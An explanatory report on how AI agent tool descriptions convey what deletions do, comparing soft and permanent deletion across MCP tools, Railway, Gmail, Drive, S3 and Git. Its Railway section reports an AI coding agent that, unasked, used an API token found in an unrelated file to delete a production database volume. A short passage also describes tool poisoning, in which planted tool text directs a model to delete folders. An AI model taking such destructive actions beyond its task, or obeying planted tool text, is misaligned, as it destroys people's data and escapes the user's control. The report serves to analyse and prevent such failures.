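# How tool descriptions shape what people and AI agents believe a deletion will do

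## What a tool description is and who relies on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. The model does this by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model. It might use them to search a mailbox, edit a file or delete a database. Each tool has a tool description, made up of a name, explanatory text and a list of parameters. This description is usually the only information the model has about the tool, and the person supervising the agent often has no more.

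A vague description of a weather tool does little harm, because the model can call the tool, look at the result and try again. Testing a deletion tool in the same way may destroy data. Anyone who wants to know beforehand whether a deletion is permanent, or whether deleting a folder also deletes its contents, has to find the answer in the tool's description or elsewhere.

### How an agent comes to call a tool

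A language model only produces output, so another program has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes this cycle. An application sends the model the user's message and definitions of the available tools. The model replies with either an ordinary answer or a structured block containing a tool's name and arguments. The application reads the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same cycle.

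Often one company writes the application and another writes the tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting the two. The server is the program that offers tools and carries out calls to them. The client program, which some papers call the host, is the application in which the user works with the agent. In the July 2026 version of the standard (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the client program gets the tool definitions from the server with a `tools/list` request and passes them to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client program sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments.

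The definitions reach the model as text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's software builds them into a system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation. OpenAI inserts them in a similar place, counts them toward the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, and bills for them. Anthropic asks for "extremely detailed descriptions" of at least three or four sentences each, and calls them by far the most important factor in how well tools work. OpenAI also wants clear and detailed text, but suggests shortening descriptions when an application runs into its limits. A sentence about how to recover a deleted item is easy to cut because the tool runs just as well without it.

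While planning, the model can normally read a tool's description but not its code, and MCP has no built-in way to check one against the other. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "visibility gap". A coding agent could read the server's source files if they happened to be on its disk, but the ordinary sequence of calls does not include that step.

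*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which the model loads only the tool definitions that seem relevant to the user's request, then writes a program that calls the tools. Intermediate results stay in the program's environment, and only the final result returns to the model. A loop in such a program could call a deletion tool hundreds of times before the model sees any result, so a misreading of the tool's description at the start could affect many more deletions.

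### An invented tool: remove_item

Suppose a company runs an online workspace where teams keep documents and folders, and its MCP server offers this tool:

```json
{
  "name": "remove_item",
  "description": "Removes the item with the given ID.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "ID of the item to remove"
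      }
    },
    "required": ["item_id"]
  }
}
```

This is a complete and valid definition. A user asks the agent to clear out last year's project folders, the model finds one with the ID `fld_2041`, and the client program sends the server a request whose core is:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "remove_item",
    "arguments": { "item_id": "fld_2041" }
  }
}
```

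The server runs its code and sends the model a line of text such as "Item removed." This reply confirms that the call succeeded, but it doesn't show whether the folder is in a trash bin or permanently deleted, or what happened to the forty documents inside it.

### Who reads the description

The model reads tool descriptions to choose an action. It compares `remove_item` with the other tools listed, perhaps `archive_item` or `move_item`, and judges which one fits the request. Model Context Protocol documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own, based on the context and the user's prompts. If the descriptions do not explain how removing differs from archiving, the model can rely only on the tools' names and what it learned in training about tools with similar names.

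The user reads the tool description, if at all, when granting access to a server or approving a particular call. Under the Model Context Protocol's security principles, client programs must obtain explicit consent before calling any tool, and users should understand what each tool does before they authorize it. The protocol cannot enforce either principle. Client programs should also show the user the inputs to a call before sending it. In the example, the input is `fld_2041`. A user who recognises the ID can tell which folder it refers to, but not what the call will do to it.

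Permission to use a tool can also cover more than its wording suggests. Anthropic advises developers to merge related operations into a single tool with an `action` parameter, because a short list is easier for models to navigate. If the workspace company followed that advice with a single `manage_items` tool, a user who allowed it in order to rename files could also be allowing deletion.

Finally, the client program determines whether the user sees an approval prompt. In MCP's architecture, the host application enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions. The protocol's documentation recommends confirmation for "sensitive operations" but doesn't list them, so the makers of each client program choose which ones need confirmation. They can base that choice on the tool's name, the user's settings, or annotations, which are optional machine-readable labels such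 as one that marks a tool as destructive. Client programs must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

The model, the client program and the user are not three independent checks, because all three can be misled by the same text. If the text makes a permanent deletion look like tidying up, the model calls the tool and the client program may not ask for approval. If it does, the user will probably see the same words that misled the model.

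### Terms for what a deletion does

The distinctions that `remove_item` blurs have fairly settled names in software engineering, though usage varies from one company to the next.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Any change a tool makes beyond returning an answer | A tool sends an email |
| Soft delete | A removal that hides data or schedules it for erasure, so that someone can restore it for a time | A mail program moves a message to the trash |
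| Permanent delete | A removal that the person or agent making it has no available way to reverse | A script erases a database that has no backup |
| Recovery window | The period in which someone can restore a soft-deleted item | A service keeps deleted documents for 30 days |
| Cascade | The deletion of further items because they belong to the item deleted | Deleting a publisher's record also deletes the records of its books |

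Deletion is one kind of side effect a tool can have. A cascading deletion can be soft or permanent. A deletion is permanent if the person or agent who made it can't recover the data afterwards, even if copies survive somewhere out of their reach.

### Why the verb does not settle it

The technical standards don't support reading "delete" as permanent and "remove" as something milder. *DELETE* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), a section of the web's HTTP standard, defines the DELETE request as a request for a server to break the link between an address and what the address currently provides. The server may or may not destroy the underlying data.

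Under Google's design rules for APIs (the sets of calls through which programs use a service), a call whose name begins with "Delete" can remove an item permanently or leave it recoverable. Google's *Standard methods* reserves such names for deletion calls and notes that deletion is "usually permanent". But Google's *Soft delete* requires a service that supports restoring items to make that same call mark the item as deleted and keep it in the system. Two services can therefore both follow the rules and offer a call named `DeleteBook`, but differ on whether the book can be restored. A soft delete should return the book's record, while a permanent one should normally return nothing, but a caller sees the reply only after the deletion.

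A single argument can determine whether a deletion is reversible. Secrets Manager, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, stores passwords and keys. According to AWS's *DeleteSecret* page, a deletion call normally starts a 30-day recovery window, which the caller can shorten to as little as 7 days. If the caller sets the optional parameter `ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery`, the secret is permanently lost with no recovery window. The page lists one permission for the call and no separate one for the forced version. Google added a stricter rule in April 2026. Services that offer immediate permanent deletion, called "Expunge", must require a permission for it separate from the ordinary permission to delete.

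Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the caller's rights as well as the system's design. When a user of Google Drive in an organisation empties the trash, that user can no longer recover the files. According to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*, an administrator with the right privilege can restore them for a further 25 days, after which Google purges the data. The administrator cannot pick out one file, and has to restore everything the user deleted in a chosen range of dates.

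An agent can often undo less than the user can, because it is limited to what its tools and permissions allow. If the workspace server offers `remove_item` but no `restore_item`, an agent confined to those tools can't undo a removal, even when the user could do so with one click on the company's website.

### Four questions to ask of a deletion tool

OpenAI recommends an "intern test" for function definitions, in which developers check whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model gets and, if not, what that person would ask. An intern told to clear out old folders with `remove_item` would probably ask something like the last three questions below. AWS's description of its deletion call is a useful comparison.

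| Question | `remove_item` | `DeleteSecret` |
|---|---|---|
| What does the call remove? | The item with the given ID | The secret that the caller names |
| What else goes with it? | No answer | All versions of the secret |
| Is restoration possible, and for how long? | No answer | Yes, for 7 to 30 days; not if the caller forces deletion |
| Who can restore it? | No answer | Partial answer: the text names the restoring call, `RestoreSecret`, but not who has the right to make it |

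The comparison is a little unfair, since AWS wrote a reference page for programmers and `remove_item` has one line. But a developer who turned `DeleteSecret` into a tool for agents would have to decide how much of that page to include in the tool's description, and the tool would run equally well with none of it.

The description in `remove_item` fits very different programs. One server might move the folder to a trash bin for 30 days. Another might erase the folder and every document in it at once. A third might erase the folder only if it is empty, which is the default that Google prescribes (a caller there has to set a `force` option to delete the contents too). A fourth might only take the folder off the team's list and leave it in its owner's account. Someone who removes a document because it contains personal data might also mistake a soft delete for a permanent one and leave the data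 where it was.

For tools that create something temporary, such as a shopping basket, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation recommends putting the retention policy in the description ("baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity") so that the model has this information when deciding what to do. The same page has no matching advice for tools that destroy things, where the information matters at least as much.

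### Ambiguous, false and malicious descriptions

A description can mislead without being false. The text of `remove_item` is ambiguous because it fits both what the code does and several things it does not do. A false description conflicts with the code, which can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, the workspace company might have written "Moves the item to the trash for 30 days" and later dropped the trash bin without updating the text. Shi and colleagues found mismatches in about a tenth of the tools they examined, and they name stale documentation and imprecise specification among the ordinary causes.

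They also give a formal definition. Write Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, each in a claimed version (from the description) and an actual version (from the code). A tool T is inconsistent when

$$(\Phi_{claim} \neq \Phi_{act}) \lor (\Psi_{act} \nsubseteq \Psi_{claim})$$

The paper counts a tool's description as inconsistent if the tool does something other than what the description conveys, or has at least one effect that the description leaves out. Its starkest example of the first kind is a tool that is described as searching local files by name but deletes the named file. An example of the second is a search tool that also changes the access permissions on the folder it searches. The paper also counts ambiguous descriptions as inconsistent, such as "process local files", which could mean searching, renaming, compressing or deleting them.

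By this definition, a version of `remove_item` that erased a folder's contents without saying so in its description would be inconsistent, because that effect is outside the claimed set. That seems right, but taken literally, the second condition would also rule out a tool whose description didn't mention that it writes an entry to a server log, and no short text could list every such effect. For deletion, a more workable test is whether the missing fact would have changed what the model, the user or the client program decided. The four questions are meant to identify those facts.

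Malicious descriptions are a separate problem. In an attack known as tool poisoning, someone writes a tool's text to steer the model, for example by adding an instruction to call `remove_item` on every folder before doing anything else. Such text may be internally consistent, so a check for accuracy can miss it, and advice on clear wording doesn't help against someone who intends harm. The defence is deciding which servers to trust. The rest of this report mainly covers ambiguity and honest error, which the people who write and build tools can fix far more easily.

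## Railway's volume deletion: permanent by API, reversible on the dashboard

Railway is a cloud company that runs its customers' applications and databases. It keeps a database's files on a volume, a storage disk attached to the program that uses it. In April 2026, a customer could delete a volume on Railway's website (the dashboard) or by having a program send a request to the company's API. The dashboard kept the volume for 48 hours so the customer could restore it, while the API call, `volumeDelete`, erased it immediately. On 24 April, an AI agent made that call on the volume holding the live database of PocketOS, a small software company.

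### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

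For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves to a service that a program may make requests. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line program, but it also authorised the deletion of volumes. The agent then used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway this:

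```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

A "mutation" is a request that changes data in GraphQL, the query language of Railway's API. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold PocketOS's production data, the records its customers were using that day. The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

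When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It also wrote that it had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared between environments and had not read Railway's documentation. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes it after the event, from the conversation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also points to research in which agents tailored their answers to please the user. Crane's post reproduces the command and the explanation but does not include a log of the steps that led to them.

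### The recovery, and the conflicting dates

Within ten minutes Crane had written publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and rental firms had no record of the customers who had been arriving to collect cars. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

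Railway then recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS was "back up with all their data", and Crane announced the recovery on X. The founder's report of a three-month gap and the company's report of a full recovery are both credible, since they describe different days. Anyone who looks up the incident may learn only about the loss. The entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery.

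Crane wrote on a Saturday that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he called 23 April the day before it. That puts the deletion on Friday 24 April, the date Live Science also gives. Good Morning America (2026) called Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which fits Crane's post but not the deletion. It also reported that Crane announced the recovery that Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows his message dated Monday 27 April. A time difference would explain this, since Sunday evening in the United States is already Monday in Europe. Crane and Cooper both said the restoration took 30 minutes, but they were counting from when they made contact with each other, well over a day after the agent's call.

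Neither man said which copy Railway used to restore the data. Abdelwahab describes backups that customers schedule themselves and offsite "disaster backups" that Railway keeps for everyone in case it loses hardware or a datacentre. He also writes that the API call made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that at least some still existed. But customers had little reason to count on them. That same spring, a Railway employee had told grygoriiperkhun9075 (2026), in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, that "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". The employee may have meant only copies that customers could request. If so, Crane could not have reversed the deletion himself, and he got his data back only because Railway chose to help and had a copy.

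### Two routes to the same deletion

Abdelwahab had explained the dashboard's deletion procedure in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. A deletion begins as a staged change, which does nothing until the user deploys it. The server then checks the user's rights, marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead, and emails the administrators. If one of them cancels, the server clears the mark and restores the volume. If nobody cancels, the machine holding the data runs `zfs destroy -r`, which erases the volume and everything beneath it.

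| In April 2026 | Dashboard | `volumeDelete` through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Check before deletion | Administrator rights, plus two-factor authentication if configured | A token with sufficient access |
| What the request identifies | A volume and an environment | A volume |
| When the data goes | After 48 hours | At once |
| Warning to administrators | Email with a restoration link | None |
| Way for the customer to undo it | Cancel within 48 hours | None |

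The earlier post includes simplified code for choosing between delayed and immediate deletion. The code deletes immediately and irreversibly unless the request asks for a delay and includes both a user and the ID of a staged change. The dashboard requested the delay. Abdelwahab does not mention `volumeDelete` in that post, and that call may have run through different code, but the same defaults would make deletions permanent through the API and reversible on the dashboard, as customers found.

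Abdelwahab explains the API's behaviour by saying that deployment scripts and other automated jobs had always relied on being able to authenticate, make a call, and have it run. This is a fair reason not to ask for confirmation, since a script that deletes a test volume every night has no use for the question, but it is a much weaker reason not to keep the data for two days. Keeping the data would have taken up space but left the scripts working as before.

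### The wrong volume on 13 April

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a production database through the same call. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's help forum, describes a PostgreSQL database service that couldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer used `volumeDelete` to remove one of them and clear the conflict, but that volume held the production data. The customer then asked for any snapshot from before about 20:40 UTC that day.

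A Railway employee answered that the call "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", and quoted the warning in the API documentation. The employee added that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The employee did not offer a disaster backup. The customer had opened a second thread about the same loss, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, and closed it with no recovery reported there.

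In both cases, someone was trying to repair a fault, thought deleting a volume would fix it, and was wrong about which data the volume held. The customer's account mentions no AI agent or stray token, so an ordinary mistake and the missing recovery window were enough to lose a database. The customer's case also makes Cooper's first reaction to Crane look odd. It is unclear exactly what he meant should not have been possible, but less than two weeks earlier his own support staff had told a customer that the documentation covered this behaviour.

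### What the documentation said

The warning that the employee quoted comes from Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*. In a copy from 14 April, the entry for deleting a volume has one sentence of explanation: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." That was true, and it is clearer about whether the data can be restored than many tools' descriptions are. But someone who knew the dashboard could easily misjudge it, because the page did not mention that the dashboard worked differently.

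Elsewhere Railway wrote about the 48-hour window as though it applied to all deletions. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab told readers that "you get a 48-hour grace period where you can undo deletions". The employee who answered grygoriiperkhun9075 also said the window applied to any deleted volume, and made no exception for the API. *Public API*, Railway's current introduction to the API, calls it "the same API that powers the Railway dashboard", so a programmer could reasonably expect deletion to work the same way in both. After the PocketOS deletion, Cooper called `volumeDelete` a "legacy endpoint", but in the April documentation Railway presented it as the ordinary way to delete a volume and did not mark it as out of date.

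The sentence about permanence also didn't specify which environments the deletion would affect. Railway distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, such as staging or production. `volumeDelete` takes a volume ID and has no field for an environment. A careful reader might infer that the call could affect more than one environment, but the entry did not state this. If the agent's own explanation is right, that was the information it was missing.

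Railway's *Backups* page includes the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" in a list of caveats near the bottom. Crane quoted it after the loss and called it "buried". The word "wiping" could also mislead readers. When muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* in May, someone on the forum replied that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one. Someone who understood the words that way could read the caveat and conclude that deleting a volume left its backups intact.

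Railway's current guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, repeats the caveat about wiping, then removes the doubt by adding, "Backups protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself." To protect against deletion, it recommends storing copies outside the project. This gives customers planning backups advice they can act on, which the caveat alone did not.

### How far the wording was to blame

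Railway's wording probably had little effect on the agent's decision to delete the volume. The agent had no tool description of the kind that an MCP server supplies. Third parties have wrapped the call as a tool, for example the one listed on Glama's *volume_delete* page, but the agent wrote its own request and sent it straight to the API. There is no evidence that it had read the permanence warning, and by its own account it had not, so a better-worded warning on that page would probably not have changed its decision. It might have known the name `volumeDelete` from training, or got it from the schema, a list of available calls that Railway's API provides on request.

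If the agent had opened the page, it would have learned that the deletion was permanent. But an agent that believes a volume holds only staging data may still delete it, since people build staging environments to be expendable. As far as anyone can tell, the agent was mistaken about which data it was deleting, so a sentence stating that the call removes the volume from every environment would have been more likely to prevent the deletion.

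The agent's instructions also had a gap. It quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a request to Railway's API. The agent itself concluded afterwards that deleting a database volume is far worse than the examples in the rule, so it is hard to blame the failure on that wording. Crane's broader point holds however the rule is read. A rule in a prompt is advice to the model, and nothing on Railway's side enforced this one.

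Wording had more influence on Crane, who made two decisions long before the agent ran. One was to create the token and leave it in a file. He says Railway's token screen didn't warn him that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab largely concedes this. The token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and he says the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

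Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, but Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. A 2024 copy of Railway's documentation, *Use the Public API*, supports Railway at least in part, since it already distinguished tokens tied to a team from personal tokens with access to all of a user's resources. Crane also complained that he could not limit a token by operation, and none of the three kinds of token that customers create in the dashboard allows that. (Railway's fourth option, a login system for outside applications, lets users grant particular permissions.) A token restricted to staging should have kept the agent away from production, but one restricted to the production environment, where a company would normally manage its public domains, might still have allowed the deletion.

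Crane's other decision was to rely on backups that would be deleted along with the volume. The documentation did mention this, but in a list of caveats and with an ambiguous verb. A plain statement beside the button for scheduling backups might have led him to look for somewhere else to keep a copy. It might also have made no difference, since people often skip warnings, and Crane does not say whether he had already seen the line in the documentation.

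Even so, a recovery window on the API call would have protected PocketOS more reliably than any improvement in wording. The customer's mistake on 13 April also shows the limits of warnings. That person chose `volumeDelete` deliberately, and the page documenting it had a clear warning about permanence, but they picked the wrong one of two volumes, which a person can do even with the warning in view.

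### What Railway changed

Railway's main remedy was to make the API behave like the dashboard. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, `volumeDelete` now soft-deletes a volume for 48 hours, whereas before it removed volumes immediately "with no recovery path". This would very likely have saved both databases, because Crane knew about the deletion within ten minutes and the customer of 13 April could give the time of theirs almost to the minute. It would not have prevented either deletion or spared PocketOS an outage. A reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* explains that a soft-deleted volume is effectively frozen and is restored through a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators. A customer who misses the email and notices the loss after the 48 hours is no better off than before. The change also doesn't help anyone who wipes a volume,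 as the reply to muckenhammer-create shows.

In a copy from August 2026, months after the change, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still contained the sentence about permanent deletion. The outdated sentence errs on the safe side for someone worried about losing data, but it misleads someone who needs personal records gone today, because they aren't permanently deleted until two days later.

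The API's reply caused trouble too. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes how a customer, meirelon, tried that August to delete a volume left over from moving a database to another region. The command-line program printed that it had deleted the volume, and the API returned `true`, but the volume stayed in the list. Thinking the deletion had failed, meirelon tried several other ways, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service. Railway's support bot then explained that the first deletion had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour retention period. meirelon suggested a message such as "queued for deletion", with the retention period included, which would have made the later attempts unnecessary. An agent given the same misleading reply might also keep trying, and some of its attempts could be harder to undo.

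Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. Abdelwahab presents this as the fix for the cascade that made PocketOS's backups appear to be gone after the API call. With this delay, Crane should have been able to see his recent backups on the Friday afternoon instead of going back three months. Since the volume itself now survives for the same two days, keeping the backups helps mostly when the volume's contents were damaged before the deletion. The backups are still not an independent copy. The backups page still includes the caveat about wiping, and according to Railway's Postgres guide, only offsite copies survive once someone has deleted a volume or project.

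A third measure is aimed at AI agents directly. In its command-line reference, Railway says that `railway volume files delete`, which deletes a file inside a volume, "refuses to run when invoked by an AI agent". This would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent deleted a whole volume and did not use the command-line program. The reference lists no such refusal for `railway volume delete`, which removes everything on the volume and accepts a `--yes` option to skip confirmation. One possible reason for the stricter rule on the smaller deletion is that a deleted volume now has a recovery window, while the reference lists none for a single file.

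The tokens have changed least. Abdelwahab promised to review the screen where customers create them, and the current documentation has a table of the uses for each kind of token, with a note that the account token has "the broadest scope". A similar warning on the creation screen could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, if Crane is right that he would not have kept the token. But customers still cannot use the dashboard to create a token limited to managing domains.

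Abdelwahab would prefer agents to use Railway's own MCP server, where the user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects to share, and leaves no token on disk. He writes that because the server offers a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This is too strong, because an agent connected to the server may still be able to act outside it. The agent at PocketOS found a token in a file and wrote its own request without using tools Railway had prepared, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same on any machine where it can run commands and read a token like Crane's.

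## What "delete" does in mail, cloud storage and version control

Railway's dashboard and API deleted volumes differently, and the same split exists in far more widely used software. Pressing Delete in Gmail moves a message to the trash for 30 days, but calling `messages.delete` through the API erases it immediately. An agent asked to "delete the newsletters" therefore has to choose between `messages.delete` and `messages.trash`, which does what the button does.

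### Gmail

Gmail's delete button moves a message to the trash. The user can move it back out for 30 days, after which Gmail erases it, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. To erase it sooner, the user has to open the trash and click "Delete forever". The API call that matches the delete button is `messages.trash`, which also moves the message to the trash, according to Google's *Method* page for it.

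According to Google's *Method* page for `messages.delete`, the call "immediately and permanently deletes" one message, the operation "cannot be undone", and programmers should prefer `messages.trash`. The call deletes nothing else, and neither the agent nor the user can recover the message.

An organisation's administrator can sometimes recover permanently deleted email. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, administrators have 25 days to do so, the same as for Drive files, but they can't recover drafts. Google doesn't mention API deletions there, but the wording seems to cover them.

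The two calls also need different permissions. `messages.trash` needs only permission to modify mail, while `messages.delete` requires full access to the mailbox. An agent with only the narrower permission can't permanently delete a message this way, even if its tools are badly described.

Google's warnings are inconsistent. In Debian's copy of the programming documentation, *gmail_v1.users.messages.html*, the summary of `delete` includes the full warning, but the summary of `batchDelete` says only "Deletes many messages by message ID" and notes that the messages may not have existed. `batchDelete` is the more dangerous call. Muhammad points out in *Gmail API batchDelete* that it can erase 1,000 messages in one request without sending any to the trash.

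Google's help pages for ordinary users also conflict. According to *Gmail messages are missing*, an email deleted on any synced device "is deleted forever", which is hard to reconcile with the 30 days that deleted mail stays in the trash.

### Google Drive

In the current Drive API, a program trashes a file by calling `files.update`, the general call for changing a file, and setting the file's `trashed` field to true. The program can restore the file within 30 days by setting the field back to false. In a user's own Drive, only the file's owner can trash it. Trashing a folder also trashes its contents.

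The `files.delete` call skips the trash and permanently erases the file. If the target is a folder, Google also deletes everything inside it that the user owns. Other people's files in the folder survive. According to a note on an outdated parameter, Drive moves a file that has lost its last folder to the top level of its owner's Drive. Anyone the user had shared a deleted file with loses access to it. Only an administrator may be able to restore the file, within the 25 days described earlier.

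Google tells people using Drive's website to click "Move to Trash" if they own a file and "Remove" if they don't. Moving a file to the trash starts a 30-day countdown to its erasure for everyone. Removing a file leaves it available to other people, even if the person who removed it then empties their trash. Google also tells users that they "may be able to recover files that have been deleted forever".

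### Amazon S3

Amazon S3 is AWS's storage service, which keeps files as "objects" in containers called buckets. Its call for deleting one object is `DeleteObject`, and the result depends on a setting of the bucket that doesn't appear in the request. AWS's *DeleteObject* page distinguishes these cases:

- If versioning is off, S3 permanently deletes the object.
- If versioning is on, S3 keeps the object and adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the current version.
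- If someone has suspended versioning, S3 adds a marker but permanently removes any version stored under the ID "null". Versions with other IDs survive.

A delete request that includes a version ID permanently deletes that version. If the request has no version ID, the same code can hide a file in one bucket and permanently delete it in another.

After S3 adds a delete marker, an ordinary request for the object returns a "not found" error, according to AWS's *Working with delete markers*. An agent that checked its work this way would conclude that the object was gone, although the data was still there. The reply to the deletion can include a header showing that the current version is a delete marker, but this doesn't prove the deletion was reversible. S3 also adds a marker when it erases the "null" version in a bucket with suspended versioning.

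A versioned bucket has no fixed recovery window. The older version stays until someone or an automatic cleanup rule deletes it. One way to restore the object is to delete its delete marker, which requires permission to delete specific versions. AWS keeps that permission separate from the ordinary delete permission, so an administrator can withhold it to let an agent hide objects but not erase their older versions. The agent then can't remove its own delete markers either.

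When a person deletes an object in AWS's web console, the result also depends on the bucket's versioning setting. In a versioned bucket, the object disappears from the normal list, but selecting "Show versions" reveals the delete marker and the older copies. An unversioned bucket has no older copies to show.

### Git and work that was never committed

With Git, recovery depends mostly on what the user has saved. A programmer edits files in the working tree, an ordinary folder on disk. The command `git add` copies changes into a staging area called the index, and `git commit` records the staged files as a snapshot in the project's history.

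Deleting a committed file in Git loses very little. In an example from the `git restore` manual, a user deletes `hello.c` by mistake and gets it back from the index with one command. If the user commits the deletion, earlier commits still contain the file. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* demonstrates this with a 5 MB archive that a programmer adds by accident and removes in the next commit. Everyone who later copies the full history still downloads the archive. For the same reason, deleting a file that contains a password doesn't remove the password from the history.

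Git can usually bring back whole commits too. The manual for `git reset` lists `git reset --hard HEAD~3`, which drops the last three commits from a branch, under the heading "Undo commits permanently". But the data recovery chapter shows how to find dropped commits in the reflog, a log of recent positions, and attach a new branch to them. Git's cleanup removes such commits only once nothing points to them and they are a few months old.

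Uncommitted work has much less protection. According to Git's *Undoing Things*, anything a user loses that was never committed "is likely never to be seen again". Copes, in *Discard working changes carefully*, applies this only to content that never reached the index or a commit, which is more exact because `git add` stores a copy that a specialist command can sometimes find later.

Suppose `plan.txt` had one line at the last commit, and its author has since added a second line without running `git add`:

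```console
$ cat plan.txt
Launch on Monday.
Call the printer before Friday.
$ git restore plan.txt
$ cat plan.txt
Launch on Monday.
```

Before the command ran, the second line existed only on disk, and the index and the last commit held just the first line. By default, `git restore` overwrites the file on disk with the version in the index, so it erased the second line. The author's text editor might still have the line in its undo history, but Git never had a copy. If the author had run `git add plan.txt` beforehand, the index would have held both lines, and the same command would have changed nothing.

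The name `git restore` is accurate in that the command restores an earlier state, but someone who wants their latest work back could easily misread it. The manual summarises the command as "Restore working tree files" and contains no warning about losing edits. It does mention that the command deletes a tracked file if the file is missing from the version the user is restoring from. `git status` prints a clearer hint, which recommends `git restore` "to discard changes in working directory".

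Two other commands can destroy uncommitted work:

- `git clean` removes untracked files, meaning files that Git has never been told to follow. Git makes it refuse by default unless the user adds `-f`, and offers `-n` to list what would go. Adding `-x` also removes files that the project has told Git to ignore. The manual suggests this for clearing out build products, but ignored files often include local settings that exist nowhere else.
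- `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted edits to tracked files. If an untracked file is in the way of one that Git needs to write, Git deletes that too. The reflog can recover the commits it drops from a branch, but not edits that existed only on disk.

### What survives when a developer wraps a call as a tool

Glama's *delete_message* page shows an MCP tool that calls Gmail's `messages.delete`. Its whole description is "Immediately and permanently delete a message". The developer left out the statement in Gmail's documentation that the operation "cannot be undone", which "permanently" already covers, and, more importantly, the advice to prefer the trash. The same server has a `trash_message` tool, but when a model is asked to delete an email, the permanent tool's name matches the verb in the request.

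Glama's *drive_files_delete* page lists a Google Drive tool with the description "Permanently delete a file." Here too, the developer kept the statement that deletion is permanent but left out Google's sentence about folders. Drive's API uses the same calls for folders and files, so a model that passed this tool a folder's ID could erase everything the user owned inside that folder.

Another developer's description, on Glama's *delete_drive_file_tool* page, is better. It warns that the deletion is permanent and tells the model to use `trash_drive_file` for "recoverable deletion". That is more useful to a model than Google's own reference entry, which links to a guide on trashing and deleting but recommends neither. The Glama description still omits what happens to a folder's contents.

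Some tools can either move an item to the trash or erase it, and their descriptions need more care. The description on Glama's *delete_file* page is only "Delete a file from Google Drive". An optional `permanent` parameter suggests that the tool normally uses the trash, but the developer doesn't say so.

CData's *DeleteResource* (2025) describes a tool that moves an item to the trash, or permanently deletes it "if already in trash". The description is accurate, but the design makes repeating a call dangerous. An agent that lost the first reply, or doubted it as meirelon did at Railway, might repeat the call and permanently delete the file it had just moved to the trash.

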